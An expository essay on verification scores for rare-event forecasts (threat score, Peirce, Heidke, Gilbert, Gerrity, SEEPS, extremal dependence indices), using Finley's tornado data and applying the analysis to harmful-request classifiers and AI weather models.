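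| Correct negatives | Hits expected by chance | Threat score | Gilbert | Peirce | Heidke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,680 | 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| **2,680 (actual)** | 1.8 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 59 | 28.0 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 35.7 | 0.23 | −0.09 | −0.23 | −0.19 |

Finley's warnings would have been no better than random ones with 59 correct negatives, and worse than random with 20. The threat score is 0.23 in every case. The table also shows that correct negatives affect the Gilbert score, through n in the chance term, although the effect is slight when events are rare. DTC's *Binary Categorical Skill Scores*, a guide to forecast-verification software, incorrectly states that they have no influence.

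Because the threat score is not corrected for chance, it can rank an unskilled forecaster above a skilled one. Suppose an event occurs in 300 of 1,000 cases. A careful forecaster issues 100 warnings, of which 90 are right, and has a threat score of 90 / 310, or 0.29. Someone who warns every time scores 0.30. *Equitability Revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) gives this kind of misranking as the reason to want an equitable score, which has the same expected value for every random or constant forecaster.

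Anyone who has only a threat score can check it against chance by comparing it with the base rate, p. Warning every time gives a threat score equal to p, and no random strategy is expected to do better, so a score above p is better than chance, whatever the number of correct negatives. The equivalent level for F1 is 2p / (1 + p), which is 0.04 at Finley's base rate but 0.67 on a test set in which half the cases are positive. An F1 of 0.65 on that test set might look respectable, but it is lower than the score from predicting positive every time.

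Sources disagree about whether rarity itself lowers the threat score. EUMeTrain's *Critical Success Index (CSI) or Threat Score (TS), and Equitable Threat Score*, a training page for forecasters, describes poorer scores for rare events. Baldwin and Kain, in *Sensitivity of Several Performance Measures to Displacement Error, Bias, and Event Frequency*, found no change with event frequency in a simple hypothetical case. Both can be right, because the answer depends on what stays fixed. Stephenson shows that the threat score can be written using only the hit rate, H, and the frequency bias, B:

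T = H / (1 + B − H).

The threat score doesn't depend on the base rate if the hit rate (H) and the frequency bias (B) are fixed. But it changes with the base rate if the hit rate and the false alarm rate are fixed, as they might be for a classifier moved to a new population. With Finley's hit rate and false alarm rate, the threat score would rise from 0.23 to 0.50 if tornadoes struck in 20% of cases.

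### Ebert and Milne's case for the Peirce score

Ebert and Milne argue that the Peirce score is the only established score that meets their three requirements for properly measuring skill at forecasting rare and severe events.

Their first requirement is that a score correct for chance, which excludes percent correct, the threat score and F1. This is reasonable as a general rule, but it matters little for the rare events they discuss, which usually have a base rate of at most 5%. Below that limit, any threat score over 0.05 is better than chance.

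Their next requirement comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes around a shop with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the man takes margarine when butter is on his list, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective writes down butter when the man takes margarine, the mistake is in the notes. Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit". A forecaster is like the detective, because forecasts have to match the weather. Ebert and Milne conclude that a measure of skill should hold the number of tornadoes fixed and score how well the forecasts matched them.

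The Peirce score does this, since it divides hits by events and false alarms by non-events. Precision fails because it divides by the number of warnings, and F1 and Doolittle's product fail because they depend on precision. The Heidke score also fails. It compares Finley with a perfect forecaster but calculates that forecaster's chance hits from Finley's 100 warnings, when a perfect forecaster would have issued only 51. With 51 warnings, the perfect forecaster would have 51 hits, of which 0.93 would be expected by chance, leaving 50.07 beyond chance. Finley's 26.18 hits beyond chance are 0.523 of that, which equals his Peirce score.

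The last requirement is that a miss should count for more than a false alarm. Ebert and Milne compare two forecasts that each have 5 hits, 500 correct negatives and 6 errors. Forecast A has 1 miss and 5 false alarms, and forecast B has 5 misses and 1 false alarm. The Heidke score is 0.619 for both, while the Peirce score is 0.823 for A and 0.498 for B.

A faced 6 events and B faced 10, which makes the example less informative. The comparison would be fairer if both forecasters faced the same 10 events and 501 non-events, with each forecaster's misses and false alarms unchanged. A would then have 9 hits and B would have 5.

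| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Peirce | Heidke | Threat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 9 | 1 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| **B** | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.45 |

All three scores now rank A higher. When forecasts cover the same events, every extra miss also means one fewer hit, so even a score with a symmetrical formula falls further for a miss than for a false alarm. Ebert and Milne prove this for the Heidke score and acknowledge that it gives forecasters the right incentive. The Peirce score differs in how much more it penalizes a miss than a false alarm.

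The Peirce score's penalty for a miss relative to a false alarm depends entirely on the base rate. In Finley's table, a miss lowers the score by 1/51 and a false alarm lowers it by 1/2,752, so one miss counts as much as 54 false alarms. If tornadoes had been twice as rare, a miss would have counted as much as about 108 false alarms, although each tornado would have done the same damage. For an event that occurs in 80% of cases, a false alarm would count four times as much as a miss. Ebert and Milne accept that this weighting becomes a drawback for severe events that are common. Even for rare events, however, the ratio doesn't depend on the harm that either error does.

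Stephenson, by contrast, considers it a weakness of the Peirce score that false alarms barely affect the score when there are many correct negatives. CAWCR notes that the score then approaches the hit rate. DTC therefore suggests the Peirce score for frequent events and the Gilbert score for rare ones.

### Avalanches and warnings that come true

The choice of score can change the warnings people receive. Ebert and Milne illustrate this with avalanche forecasts that Heierli and colleagues studied in 2004. The forecasting method finds past days with conditions similar to today's and forecasts an avalanche if at least k of those days had one. Raising k produces fewer warnings.

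| | Base rate | Best k by Peirce | Best k by Heidke | Highest precision at any k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Switzerland** | 7% | 2 | 3 | 30% |
| **Scotland** | 20% | 3 | 5 | about 50% |

The Peirce score favors more warnings in both countries, and Ebert and Milne recommend following it. Their recommendation is clearly better than maximizing percent correct, which in Switzerland would mean never forecasting an avalanche, because false alarms outnumber hits at every k. It is less clear that k = 2 is better than k = 3. At these base rates, one missed avalanche lowers the Peirce score as much as about 13 false alarms in Switzerland and 4 in Scotland, and there is no reason to think that a missed avalanche is less serious in Scotland.

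At least 70% of the Swiss avalanche forecasts were wrong whatever the value of k. Ebert and Milne think this figure should not be used to judge the forecasts. They would use percent correct to choose between two systems with equal Peirce scores, but they would not use precision even then, because it fails all three of their requirements.

Direction of fit is a good reason not to call precision a measure of the forecaster's skill, but it does not justify leaving precision out of an evaluation. Someone deciding whether to close a road after a warning needs to know how often such warnings come true. Henry Farquhar, who criticized Doolittle in 1884 for multiplying the two kinds of measure together, thought that either could be used "alone, with perfect propriety".

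The share of warnings that come true describes how well forecasts match events, and anyone can calculate it without knowing a user's costs. It is therefore relevant even if, as Ebert and Milne might reply, they are concerned with the quality of forecasts, meaning how well they match what happened, and not with their value to users. They also use the Peirce score to choose k, which determines how many false warnings people receive, though they say the acceptable amount of overforecasting depends on the event and on public trust.

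A forecaster can have a high Peirce score even when users find that most of its warnings are false, as a comparison with Finley's data shows. Suppose a rival had issued 1,051 tornado warnings, catching all 51 tornadoes with 1,000 false alarms. The rival's Peirce score would be 0.637, compared with Finley's 0.523, even though only 5% of the rival's warnings came true, compared with 28% of Finley's. The threat score reverses the ranking, at 0.049 for the rival and 0.228 for Finley. If a missed tornado is bad enough and people keep responding to the warnings, the rival may still be the better choice. Hogan and colleagues advise reporting a measure of bias beside any skill score. Here it would show that the rival forecast almost 21 tornadoes for every one that occurred, while Finley forecast about two.

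## Equitable scores and the warnings they encourage

Finley's imaginary rival, who issued 1,051 tornado warnings to catch 51 tornadoes, had a higher Peirce score than Finley. One reason meteorologists use the Peirce score anyway is a property called equitability, which Lev Gandin and Allan Murphy defined in 1992. As Hogan and colleagues summarize the definition, an equitable score has to meet two requirements:

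1. All forecasters who guess at random, or who always give the same forecast, have the same expected score, usually zero.
2. The score is a weighted sum of the four counts in the table, and the weights depend on nothing in the table except the base rate.

The first requirement excludes percent correct, which gives a higher score to always forecasting "no" than to Finley's forecasts. The second is harder to justify. Only one score for yes-or-no forecasts meets both requirements, apart from changes of scale, and it determines how likely a tornado must be before a warning is worth issuing.

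### Why only the Peirce score meets both requirements

Let p be the base rate, and let the four weights be A for a hit, B for a false alarm, C for a miss and D for a correct negative. Someone who always says "yes" has hits in a share p of cases and false alarms in the rest. Someone who always says "no" has only misses and correct negatives. Setting both of their scores to zero, and a perfect forecaster's score to 1, gives three equations:

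pA + (1 − p)B = 0

pC + (1 − p)D = 0

pA + (1 − p)D = 1.

Requiring random forecasters to score zero adds no further condition. Someone who says "yes" at random 30% of the time gets, on average, 30% of the score for always saying "yes" plus 70% of the score for always saying "no", which is zero because both scores are zero.

The three equations leave one of the four weights free, but the choice doesn't affect any forecaster's score. Forecasters can't change the number of tornadoes, so adding a constant to the weights for hits and misses raises every score equally, and lowering the weights for cases without a tornado by a matching amount cancels the change. We can therefore set D to zero. The second equation then makes C zero, the third makes A equal to 1/p, and the first makes B equal to −1/(1 − p). With these weights, the score is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, which is the Peirce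 score.

Gandin and Murphy's equitable score gives misses and false alarms the same weight, −1. With Finley's base rate, a hit then earns 54 points and a correct negative earns 0.02. Missing a tornado therefore scores 55 points less than warning of it, while a false alarm scores only 1.02 points less than a correct negative. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) makes the general point that symmetrical penalties do not guarantee balanced incentives. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) objects that scores of this kind penalize misses and false alarms equally, although the two rarely harm users equally. The better objection is that the base rate alone determines how unequal the incentives are.

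### Warning above the base rate

Since one hit pays for 54 false alarms in Finley's Peirce score, a warning raises the expected score if a tornado has more than about 1 chance in 55 of following, or 1.8%, which is the base rate. The same holds for any event. If r is the forecaster's probability for the case at hand, a warning is worth issuing when

r/p > (1 − r)/(1 − p),

which is true exactly when r is greater than p. Finley's rival did well because of this exchange rate. The rival's 23 extra hits could have paid for 1,241 extra false alarms, and the rival had only 928.

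Other scores have different thresholds. The table shows how likely a tornado would have to be for one more warning to improve Finley's expected score.

| Score | Warn when the probability exceeds | Value for Finley |
|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | 50% | 50% |
| Gilbert, Heidke | p + Heidke score × (50% − p) | 18.9% |
| Threat score, F1 | half of F1 | 18.5% |
| Peirce | p | 1.8% |

The tenfold gap between the last two rows would matter to a forecaster who could identify districts with a 5% or 10% chance of a tornado, because the Peirce score rewards warning all of them and the threat score rewards warning none. Finley's warnings came true 28% of the time, which satisfies every rule in the table except the first.

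The middle two thresholds rise with the forecaster's past success, as Taggart and colleagues point out for the threat score, so a weak forecaster gains by warning at a lower chance than a strong one would. The Peirce threshold depends on the base rate rather than the forecaster's skill, but nobody knows the base rate until the season ends. For a forecaster with no climate records, Taggart and colleagues cite a rule that estimates it as (events so far + 1) / (cases so far + 2). The threshold is then 50% before the first case and about 1% after 100 cases without a tornado. If the next case brings a tornado, the threshold jumps to nearly 2%, so a district with a 1.5% chance would get a warning before that case but not after it. Taking the base rate from a fixed period in the past would stop these jumps, but the score would no longer be exactly equitable for the cases at hand.

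### Why the "equitable threat score" is not equitable

The Gilbert skill score became known as the "equitable threat score" in the early 1990s because it gives zero both to forecasters who always say "yes" and to those who always say "no". Hogan and colleagues point out that the requirement of equitability also applies to forecasters who guess, and they use tiny samples to show that the Gilbert score doesn't meet it in that case.

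Suppose storms occur on two of four days, and a guesser picks two days at random. Of the six equally likely pairs, one includes both storm days, one includes neither, and four include exactly one.

| Storms caught | Probability | Gilbert score | Peirce and Heidke scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/6 | −1/3 | −1 |
| **Expected score** | | **1/9** | **0** |

The guesser has an expected Gilbert score of 1/9, while someone who always says "yes" scores zero. The guesser's expected score is above zero because good luck raises the score three times as much as bad luck lowers it. Someone who scored only the average table would miss this, because that table has one hit, one false alarm, one miss and one correct negative, which gives a Gilbert score of exactly zero.

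The fault is too small to matter in most evaluations. Hogan and colleagues found that a guesser's expected Gilbert score falls below 0.01 once there are more than about 30 cases, and for Finley's 2,803 forecasts it is 0.0001. They call such a score "asymptotically equitable" and recommend dropping the misleading name "equitable threat score". With other scores, a guesser's expected value approaches zero much more slowly as cases are added. Someone who issued random warnings as often as Finley warned would have an expected odds ratio skill score, (ad − bc) / (ad + bc), of −0.14 over the same 2,803 forecasts.

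Their more far-reaching proposal is to drop the second requirement. The first prevents a lucky choice of guessing strategy from outranking real skill. The main benefit of the second is that a given improvement in the table adds the same amount to a poor forecaster's score as to a good one's. Hogan and colleagues suspect that Gandin and Murphy included it mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. Its drawback is that every score of this weighted-sum form shrinks toward a fixed value as events become rarer.

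Without the second requirement, the Heidke score is equitable too. It equals the Peirce score multiplied by a factor that depends on the base rate and on how often the forecaster says "yes", so a guesser's expected score is still zero. You can make almost any other score equitable by subtracting the expected score of a guesser who issues the same number of warnings, then rescaling so that a perfect forecast still scores 1. In the four-day example, the Gilbert scores of 1, 0 and −1/3 become 1, −1/8 and −1/2, which average zero when weighted by their probabilities.

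Taggart and colleagues blame equitability for rewarding warnings at very low probabilities, and they are right if equitability means meeting both of Gandin and Murphy's requirements. But the Heidke score treats all guessers alike and still favors a threshold of 18.9% on Finley's data. The 54-to-1 exchange comes from combining equal treatment of guessers with fixed weights, so an evaluator who wants only equal treatment doesn't have to accept it.

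### Scoring three or more categories

Many warning systems and many systems that rate the risk of a request have several levels. Gandin and Murphy's requirements also apply to a scoring matrix, a table that gives the points for each combination of forecast and outcome. With more than two categories, the requirements no longer determine a single matrix. The most popular is one that Gerrity published in 1992.

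Suppose 90% of requests are harmless, 9% are borderline and 1% are dangerous. Cutting this scale at each boundary produces two yes-or-no questions: is the request at least borderline, and is it dangerous? The Gerrity score is the average of the Peirce scores for these questions, a construction that *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) describes. In Gandin and Murphy's version of the weights, each question has these points:

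| Question | Base rate | Hit | Correct negative | Miss or false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least borderline? | 10% | 9 | 0.11 | −1 |
| Dangerous? | 1% | 99 | 0.01 | −1 |

Labeling a dangerous request "dangerous" is a hit on both questions and earns (9 + 99) / 2, or 54 points. (That this matches Finley's exchange rate is a coincidence.) Labeling it "borderline" is a hit on the first question and a miss on the second, for (9 − 1) / 2, or 4 points. The full matrix is

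| | Harmless (90%) | Borderline (9%) | Dangerous (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Label: harmless** | 0.06 | −0.49 | −1.00 |
| **Label: borderline** | −0.49 | 4.51 | 4.00 |
| **Label: dangerous** | −1.00 | 4.00 | 54.00 |

The matrix is equitable because all three constant answers earn zero on average when each column is weighted by its base rate. Always answering "dangerous", for example, earns 0.9 × (−1) + 0.09 × 4 + 0.01 × 54 = 0. A perfect system earns an average of 1 point per request, with 0.54 coming from the dangerous 1% of requests and about 0.05 from the harmless 90%.

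This matrix penalizes exaggeration lightly. Calling a borderline request dangerous loses half a point, whereas calling a dangerous request borderline loses 50. Consider a request that is 95% likely to be harmless, 3% likely to be borderline and 2% likely to be dangerous. The expected points are 0.02 for "harmless", −0.26 for "borderline" and 0.25 for "dangerous". The best label is therefore "dangerous", and the middle label, "borderline", is the worst. Few people could guess this from the probabilities, and Taggart and colleagues give the lack of a transparent rule as one reason for not using such scores for warnings.

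The generous treatment of rare categories was deliberate. *The Gerrity equitable skill score as a near optimal alternative* (Livezey, 2004) recommended the Gerrity score for seasonal forecasts over a version of the Heidke score that ignored how large an error was and how difficult the forecast had been. The US National Weather Service used the Gerrity score for wind speed, among other things. *Equitable Skill Score Use in the U.S. National Weather Service* (Kluepfel, 2004) lists large rewards for correct forecasts of rare events as one of the score's properties, and reports national results for seven categories of wind. In 1999, forecasters caught 6 of 7 winds above 32 knots, and the national score was 0.54. In 2001, they caught 1 of 9, and the score was 0.38.

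The score for seven categories is an average over six boundaries, so the drop in the top category's hit rate from 86% to 11% accounts for about 0.12 of the 0.16 difference between the two years. The 2001 score covered 28,064 forecasts. With that year's base rates, one more hit in the top category would have raised it as much as avoiding about 3,100 false alarms there.

SEEPS, a descendant of the Gerrity score, now helps to rank AI weather models. Rodwell, Richardson and Hewson (2010) introduced it in *A New Equitable Score Suitable for Verifying Precipitation in NWP*. It sorts daily rainfall into dry, light and heavy, and sets the boundary between light and heavy according to the local climate, so that light rain is twice as common as heavy rain everywhere. Taggart and Loveday show that a forecast's SEEPS penalty equals the gap between its Gerrity score and that of a perfect forecast. The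 two scores therefore encourage the same forecasts.

To find out which forecasts SEEPS rewards, Taggart and Loveday imagined one weather system passing over nine places, each with a 65% chance of rain and an average of 2.9 mm. The places differed only in climate, with rain on anywhere from 10% to 90% of days. Where it normally rains on 40% of days or fewer, the best forecast under SEEPS is heavy rain (more than roughly 6 mm). Where it rains on at least 70% of days, the best forecast is dry, despite the 65% chance of rain. A developer could therefore improve a model's SEEPS score by making it too wet in deserts and too dry in rainforests.

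The base-rate rule applies here too. A 65% chance of rain is unusually high for a desert and unusually low for a rainforest, and the score rewards forecasts that reflect this difference from normal. That may suit a researcher who wants to know whether a model detects unusual weather. Someone reading the forecast as an amount of rain would need to know the local climate to interpret it.

### Hedging, and what equitability prevents

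Supporters of equitable scores often say that forecasters can't exploit them. Kluepfel writes that such scores cannot be "gamed" by a clever forecaster, and Rodwell and colleagues describe SEEPS as discouraging hedging. Hedging means issuing a forecast that differs from what one believes to raise one's score. In *The impenetrable hedge*, Jolliffe (2008) links three properties of scores to the wish to prevent hedging and says that none of them is fully understood.

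| Property | Applies to | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| **Equitable** | mainly yes-or-no and category forecasts | all guessers and constant forecasters have the same expected score |
| **Proper** | probability forecasts | stating one's true probability gives the best expected score |
| **Consistent** | single numbers, categories or yes-or-no forecasts issued under a stated rule | following the rule gives the best expected score |

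Equitability prevents one kind of manipulation. Stephenson imagines Finley tossing a coin after each tornado forecast and keeping the forecast only if the coin shows heads. This would leave about 14 hits and 37 false alarms. Percent correct would rise from 96.6% to 97.4%, but the Peirce score would fall from 0.52 to 0.26. Jolliffe notes in *Playing the score* that randomly switching forecasts from "yes" to "no", or from "no" to "yes", lowers the Peirce score, and he conjectures that equitability rules out hedging for category forecasts in general. Hogan and colleagues accept that guessers cannot gain by changing how often they say "yes", but they see no guarantee that this holds for forecasters with some skill.

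A skilled forecaster would choose which forecasts to change rather than toss a coin. Suppose a weather service instructs its staff to warn when the chance of a tornado exceeds 30%, but judges them by the Peirce score. A forecaster who sees a 5% chance improves the expected score by warning, despite the instructions. The score is equitable but not consistent with the service's rule. Squared error, by comparison, is consistent with the instruction "forecast the mean".

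Jolliffe doubts that forecasters' real beliefs are ever a plain yes or no. If so, every yes-or-no forecast departs from what the forecaster believes, and it is unclear what an honest "yes" would be. Jolliffe also suggests reversing the definition of consistency by asking which forecasting rule fits a given score. For the Peirce score, the rule is to warn when the event's probability is above its base rate, and an organization can then decide whether it wants its forecasters to do that. Taggart and Loveday would stop describing equitable scores for categories as resistant to hedging and would instead state which forecasts the scores encourage. This seems right, since that description has led people to expect a protection that the scores do not provide.

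Asking for probabilities avoids the problem but makes equitability hard to keep. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no smooth score that averages over separate forecasts can be both proper and equitable. Suppose a forecaster raises a stated probability slightly. The score improves if the event occurs and worsens if it does not. For a proper score, these two effects must balance when the stated probability equals the forecaster's belief, so the ratio between them has to change with the stated probability. An equitable score needs that ratio to stay the same, because the effects must balance at every stated probability when the event occurs at its base rate.

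Taggart and Loveday got around the proof by using scores that aren't smooth. One of these scores depends only on whether the stated probability is above the base rate. With Finley's base rate, the penalty is 0.018 for being above it when no tornado comes and 0.982 for being at or below it when one does, so the second penalty is again 54 times the first. The score is both proper and equitable, but it treats a forecast of 2% exactly like a forecast of 99%, so a wildly overconfident forecaster may score as well as an honest one. The new score gives little reason to disagree with Jolliffe and Stephenson, who think that propriety is the more fundamental property for probability forecasts and that equitability matters mainly for forecasts without probabilities.

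### When rare events deserve this much weight

Counting one hit as worth 54 false alarms is reasonable if a missed tornado does about 54 times as much harm as a false alarm. Such ratios are plausible when responding to a "yes" takes few resources. If a flag only sends a request to a slower second check, a developer might accept 99 unnecessary checks to catch one dangerous request, which is the ratio the Peirce score implies at a base rate of 1%. Large rewards for hits also make sense when nobody will act on the individual answers and the evaluator only wants to know whether a system can tell the categories apart.

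Public warnings are different because people have to respond to them. Taggart and colleagues warn that issuing them whenever the chance of an event exceeds 1% could produce so many false alarms that the public stops trusting the service. They propose deciding in advance how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed event, so that the threshold doesn't change with the base rate.

A deeper disagreement is over whether all constant forecasters deserve the same score. Hogan and colleagues think they do. Taggart and Loveday reply that constant forecasts contain equally little information about individual cases but are not equally good forecasts. Always warning of a tornado in every district is as uninformative as never warning, but it would disrupt far more lives. They suggest comparing a system with the best constant forecast for the application, which would keep a baseline without treating all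 constant forecasts as equally harmless. The drawback is that someone has to specify the application, and equitable scores are attractive partly because they seem to make that unnecessary.

A developer can also make this choice unknowingly through the design of a test set. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests and picks the threshold with the highest Peirce score. On this test set, one more hit raises the score as much as one more false alarm lowers it, so the least certain requests that the classifier flags are harmful about half the time. The Peirce score depends only on the hit rate and the false alarm rate, so the same threshold remains the best one in real traffic, provided each kind of request looks the same there. But if only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful in real traffic, about 999 of every 1,000 flags near the threshold are false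 alarms.

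## When decisive cases are very few: vanishing scores, small samples and disputed labels

If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 requests includes about ten harmful ones. Ferro (2007), in *Verification for deterministic forecasts of rare, binary events*, describes two difficulties with events this rare. The small count makes any score uncertain, and most scores also approach a fixed value as the event gets rarer, so good and bad forecasters get similar scores. Labeling mistakes make both difficulties worse, because a few mislabeled harmless requests can outnumber the harmful ones.

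### Why scores vanish

Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, studied 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir, an observatory in Scotland. They gradually raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, each time adjusting the decision threshold so that the Met Office's model forecast the event exactly as often as it occurred. They compared the model with a "persistence" forecast, which repeats the rainfall of the previous six hours.

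As the event became rarer, the hit rate fell roughly as a power of the base rate, p. The exponent was 0.21 for the Met Office and 0.48 for persistence. It would be 1 for random warnings, since they catch a share p of the events. The table shows the results if the hit rate is exactly p^0.21 for the Met Office and p^0.48 for persistence, with as many warnings as events. The odds ratio is ad/(bc).

| Base rate | Hit rate | Percent correct | Odds ratio | Threat score | Threat score, persistence |
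|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 92.3% | 36 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 38% | 98.8% | 97 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 0.1% | 23% | 99.8% | 400 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 0.01% | 14% | 99.98% | 2,000 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

As events become rarer, percent correct approaches 100% and the threat score approaches zero. Stephenson and colleagues show that the Gilbert, Heidke and Peirce scores also approach zero for any system whose hit rate approaches zero. The odds ratio grows without limit for any system whose hit rate falls more slowly than that of random warnings. A researcher could therefore conclude from the same forecasts that the model gets better or worse at predicting heavier rain, depending on the score. An earlier rainfall study found both trends, treated the falling scores as an artifact, and attributed the rising odds ratio to clearer warning signs before heavy rain. The table produces both trends without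 any such signs.

Stephenson and colleagues worry that scores near zero give the impression that nobody can forecast rare events skillfully. Such scores also make systems harder to tell apart on a chart. As the base rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the gap between the threat scores of the Met Office and persistence forecasts shrinks from 0.25 to 0.11, even though the Met Office's score goes from about twice the persistence score to seven times that score.

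However, the threat score falls partly because forecasting systems catch a smaller share of the more extreme events. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, point out that even the hit rate, whose formula does not involve the base rate, falls toward zero.

### The extreme dependency score

Since the hit rate falls in such a regular way, one can score how fast it falls. Stephenson and colleagues took a formula from the statistics of extreme values and named it the extreme dependency score:

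EDS = 2 ln((a + c)/n) / ln(a/n) − 1.

Suppose events make up a share p of all cases and there are as many warnings as events. Random warnings then produce hits in a share p² of all cases, which gives a score of 0, while perfect warnings produce hits in a share p, which gives 1. Finley's tornado forecasts score 2 × (−4.007) / (−4.606) − 1, or 0.74.

At Eskdalemuir, the score settled near 0.65 for the Met Office and 0.35 for persistence before the threshold reached 5 mm, and barely changed at higher thresholds. This helps researchers compare two models without the result depending on the choice of threshold. It is less helpful to people who need to know how often the forecast will miss an extreme event, such as those living below a dam. In the table above, the score would be 0.65 in every row, while the hit rate drops from 62% to 14%.

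The formula also leaves out false alarms. A forecaster who always says "yes" has no misses, so a equals a + c and the score is a perfect 1. Ferro and Stephenson show that one more warning raises the expected score whenever the event has any chance of happening, so the rule that maximizes the expected score is "always forecast the event."

Stephenson and colleagues acknowledged the omission and advised reporting the frequency bias too. Ferro and Stephenson go further and say that evaluators should always recalibrate the forecasts before calculating the score, so that warnings are as frequent as events. An evaluator can easily do this with rainfall amounts by moving the decision threshold, but not with Finley's forecasts, because no one can tell which 49 of his 100 warnings he would have withdrawn. His score of 0.74 is therefore somewhat inflated. By Hogan and colleagues' figures, the average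 table for random warnings as frequent as his would score 0.09, not zero.

### Three repairs

Hogan had already proposed a symmetric version of the score in 2009, which brings in the number of warnings:

SEDS = ln((a + b)(a + c)/n²) / ln(a/n) − 1.

Always saying "yes" now scores 0. But the result still changes with the base rate, even if the forecaster's hit rate (H) and false alarm rate (F) stay the same. Ferro and Stephenson removed this dependence by rewriting the original score in terms of H and p, and then replacing p with F. The result is the extremal dependence index:

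EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H).

Their symmetric extremal dependence index also uses 1 − F and 1 − H, which keeps the value the same if someone relabels events as non-events and vice versa:

SEDI = ln[F(1 − H) / (H(1 − F))] / ln[FH(1 − F)(1 − H)].

The next table compares all four. The "rival" is the imaginary forecaster who issued over a thousand tornado warnings. The forecaster is changed here to miss one of the 51 tornadoes, because SEDI is undefined if any of the four counts is zero. The last two columns show Ferro and Stephenson's example of a forecaster with a hit rate of 55% and a false alarm rate of 5%, first when events are uncommon and then when they are three times as common.

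| Score | Finley | Rival (50 hits, 1,000 false alarms) | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDS | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| SEDS | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| EDI | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SEDI | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The two newest indices don't change with the base rate, but they rank the rival above Finley even though 95% of the rival's warnings were false. If the rival had forecast all 51 tornadoes, its EDI would have been a perfect 1.

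There is a reasonable case for this ranking. EDI stays constant as a forecaster lowers the decision threshold, provided H remains the same power of F. If Finley had lowered his threshold in this way until he had 1,000 false alarms, he would have caught about 43 tornadoes. The rival caught 50, and so was better at telling dangerous cases from quiet ones. EDI measures this ability, called discrimination, but reveals little about whether the forecaster issued a sensible number of warnings.

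Recalibrating first, as Ferro and Stephenson recommend, has the same limitation. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the AI model Fuxi, forecasting ten days ahead, predicted 38 wind records in 2020, when 2,676 occurred. An evaluator who recalibrated these forecasts would lower the threshold for a warning until there were 2,676 warnings, and might find that the forecasts contained useful information about where records would occur. But anyone who used the forecasts as issued would have seen almost no warnings.

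SEDI should therefore be reported with a measure of bias. ECMWF's *Verification of extreme weather events* (2014) does this and also estimates the forecasts' economic value. *PARDIG* (2026), which presents an AI system that estimates rainfall from satellite data, also reports frequency bias with SEDI. It describes SEDI values above 0.55 as high skill for intense rain, which may be fair as a comparison with other products but is easy to misread. At a base rate of 0.1%, an unbiased system with a SEDI of 0.55 catches only one event in eight.

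Scores with the same name can also use different formulas. *Uncovering Insights of Compound Flooding with Data-Driven AI* (2025) reports a "SEDI" that divides the number of extreme water levels a model correctly predicted by the number that occurred. This is a hit rate for very high and very low water combined, with no penalty for false alarms. A model could score a perfect 1 by predicting an extreme high whenever the water was above average and an extreme low whenever it was below.

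### How much 51 tornadoes can show

The logarithms that stop these scores from vanishing distort them in small samples. Hogan and colleagues calculated the expected SEDS of a forecaster who guesses at random but issues the right number of warnings on average. With a base rate of 2% and 1,000 cases, it is around −0.5 rather than the zero a random guesser should score.

Such a sample has 20 events and about 20 warnings, so the guesser can expect only 0.4 hits. About two times in three the guesser gets no hits, and the score is −1, the lowest possible. One hit raises it only to 0.13. A forecaster with a little skill could therefore have a negative average over several small samples. Hogan and colleagues found that the problem becomes negligible once a guesser would expect about ten hits. This takes 25,000 cases at a base rate of 2% and, by the same rule, 10 million at 0.1%. A guesser could have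 expected 1.8 hits in Finley's 2,803 forecasts.

No choice of score removes sampling error. Finley correctly forecast 28 of 51 tornadoes, or 55%, and the 95% Wilson interval for the underlying hit rate runs from 41% to 68%. The interval for his false alarm rate runs only from 2.1% to 3.3%, because it is based on 2,752 cases without a tornado. Hogan and colleagues give his Peirce score of 0.52 a standard error of 0.07. Nearly all of that uncertainty therefore comes from the small number of tornadoes, and another 10,000 cases without one would hardly have reduced it.

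Even these intervals are too narrow if events come in clusters. One storm system can cause tornadoes in several districts on the same afternoon, and a forecaster who misjudges that system may miss them all. Fifty-one tornadoes then provide less evidence than 51 independent events would.

Comparing systems often takes more events than people expect. An evaluator needs about 370 events per system, seven times Finley's total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 55% and 65% if the systems are tested on separate sets of events. Testing both on the same events helps, because only the events that one caught and the other missed affect the comparison. But suppose that, out of 50 events, one system catches six that the other misses, and the reverse happens once. The first system's hit rate is ten percentage points higher, yet a split at least this uneven would occur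 one time in eight if the two were equally good.

A system can also catch every event in a small test and still have a substantial miss rate. If it misses 6% of events, its chance of catching 50 in a row is 0.94^50, or 4.5%. A perfect result on 50 events therefore rules out only miss rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of events gives this limit approximately, so ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 events without a miss. If 1 in 1,000 cases is an event, a random sample would need about 300,000 cases to contain that many.

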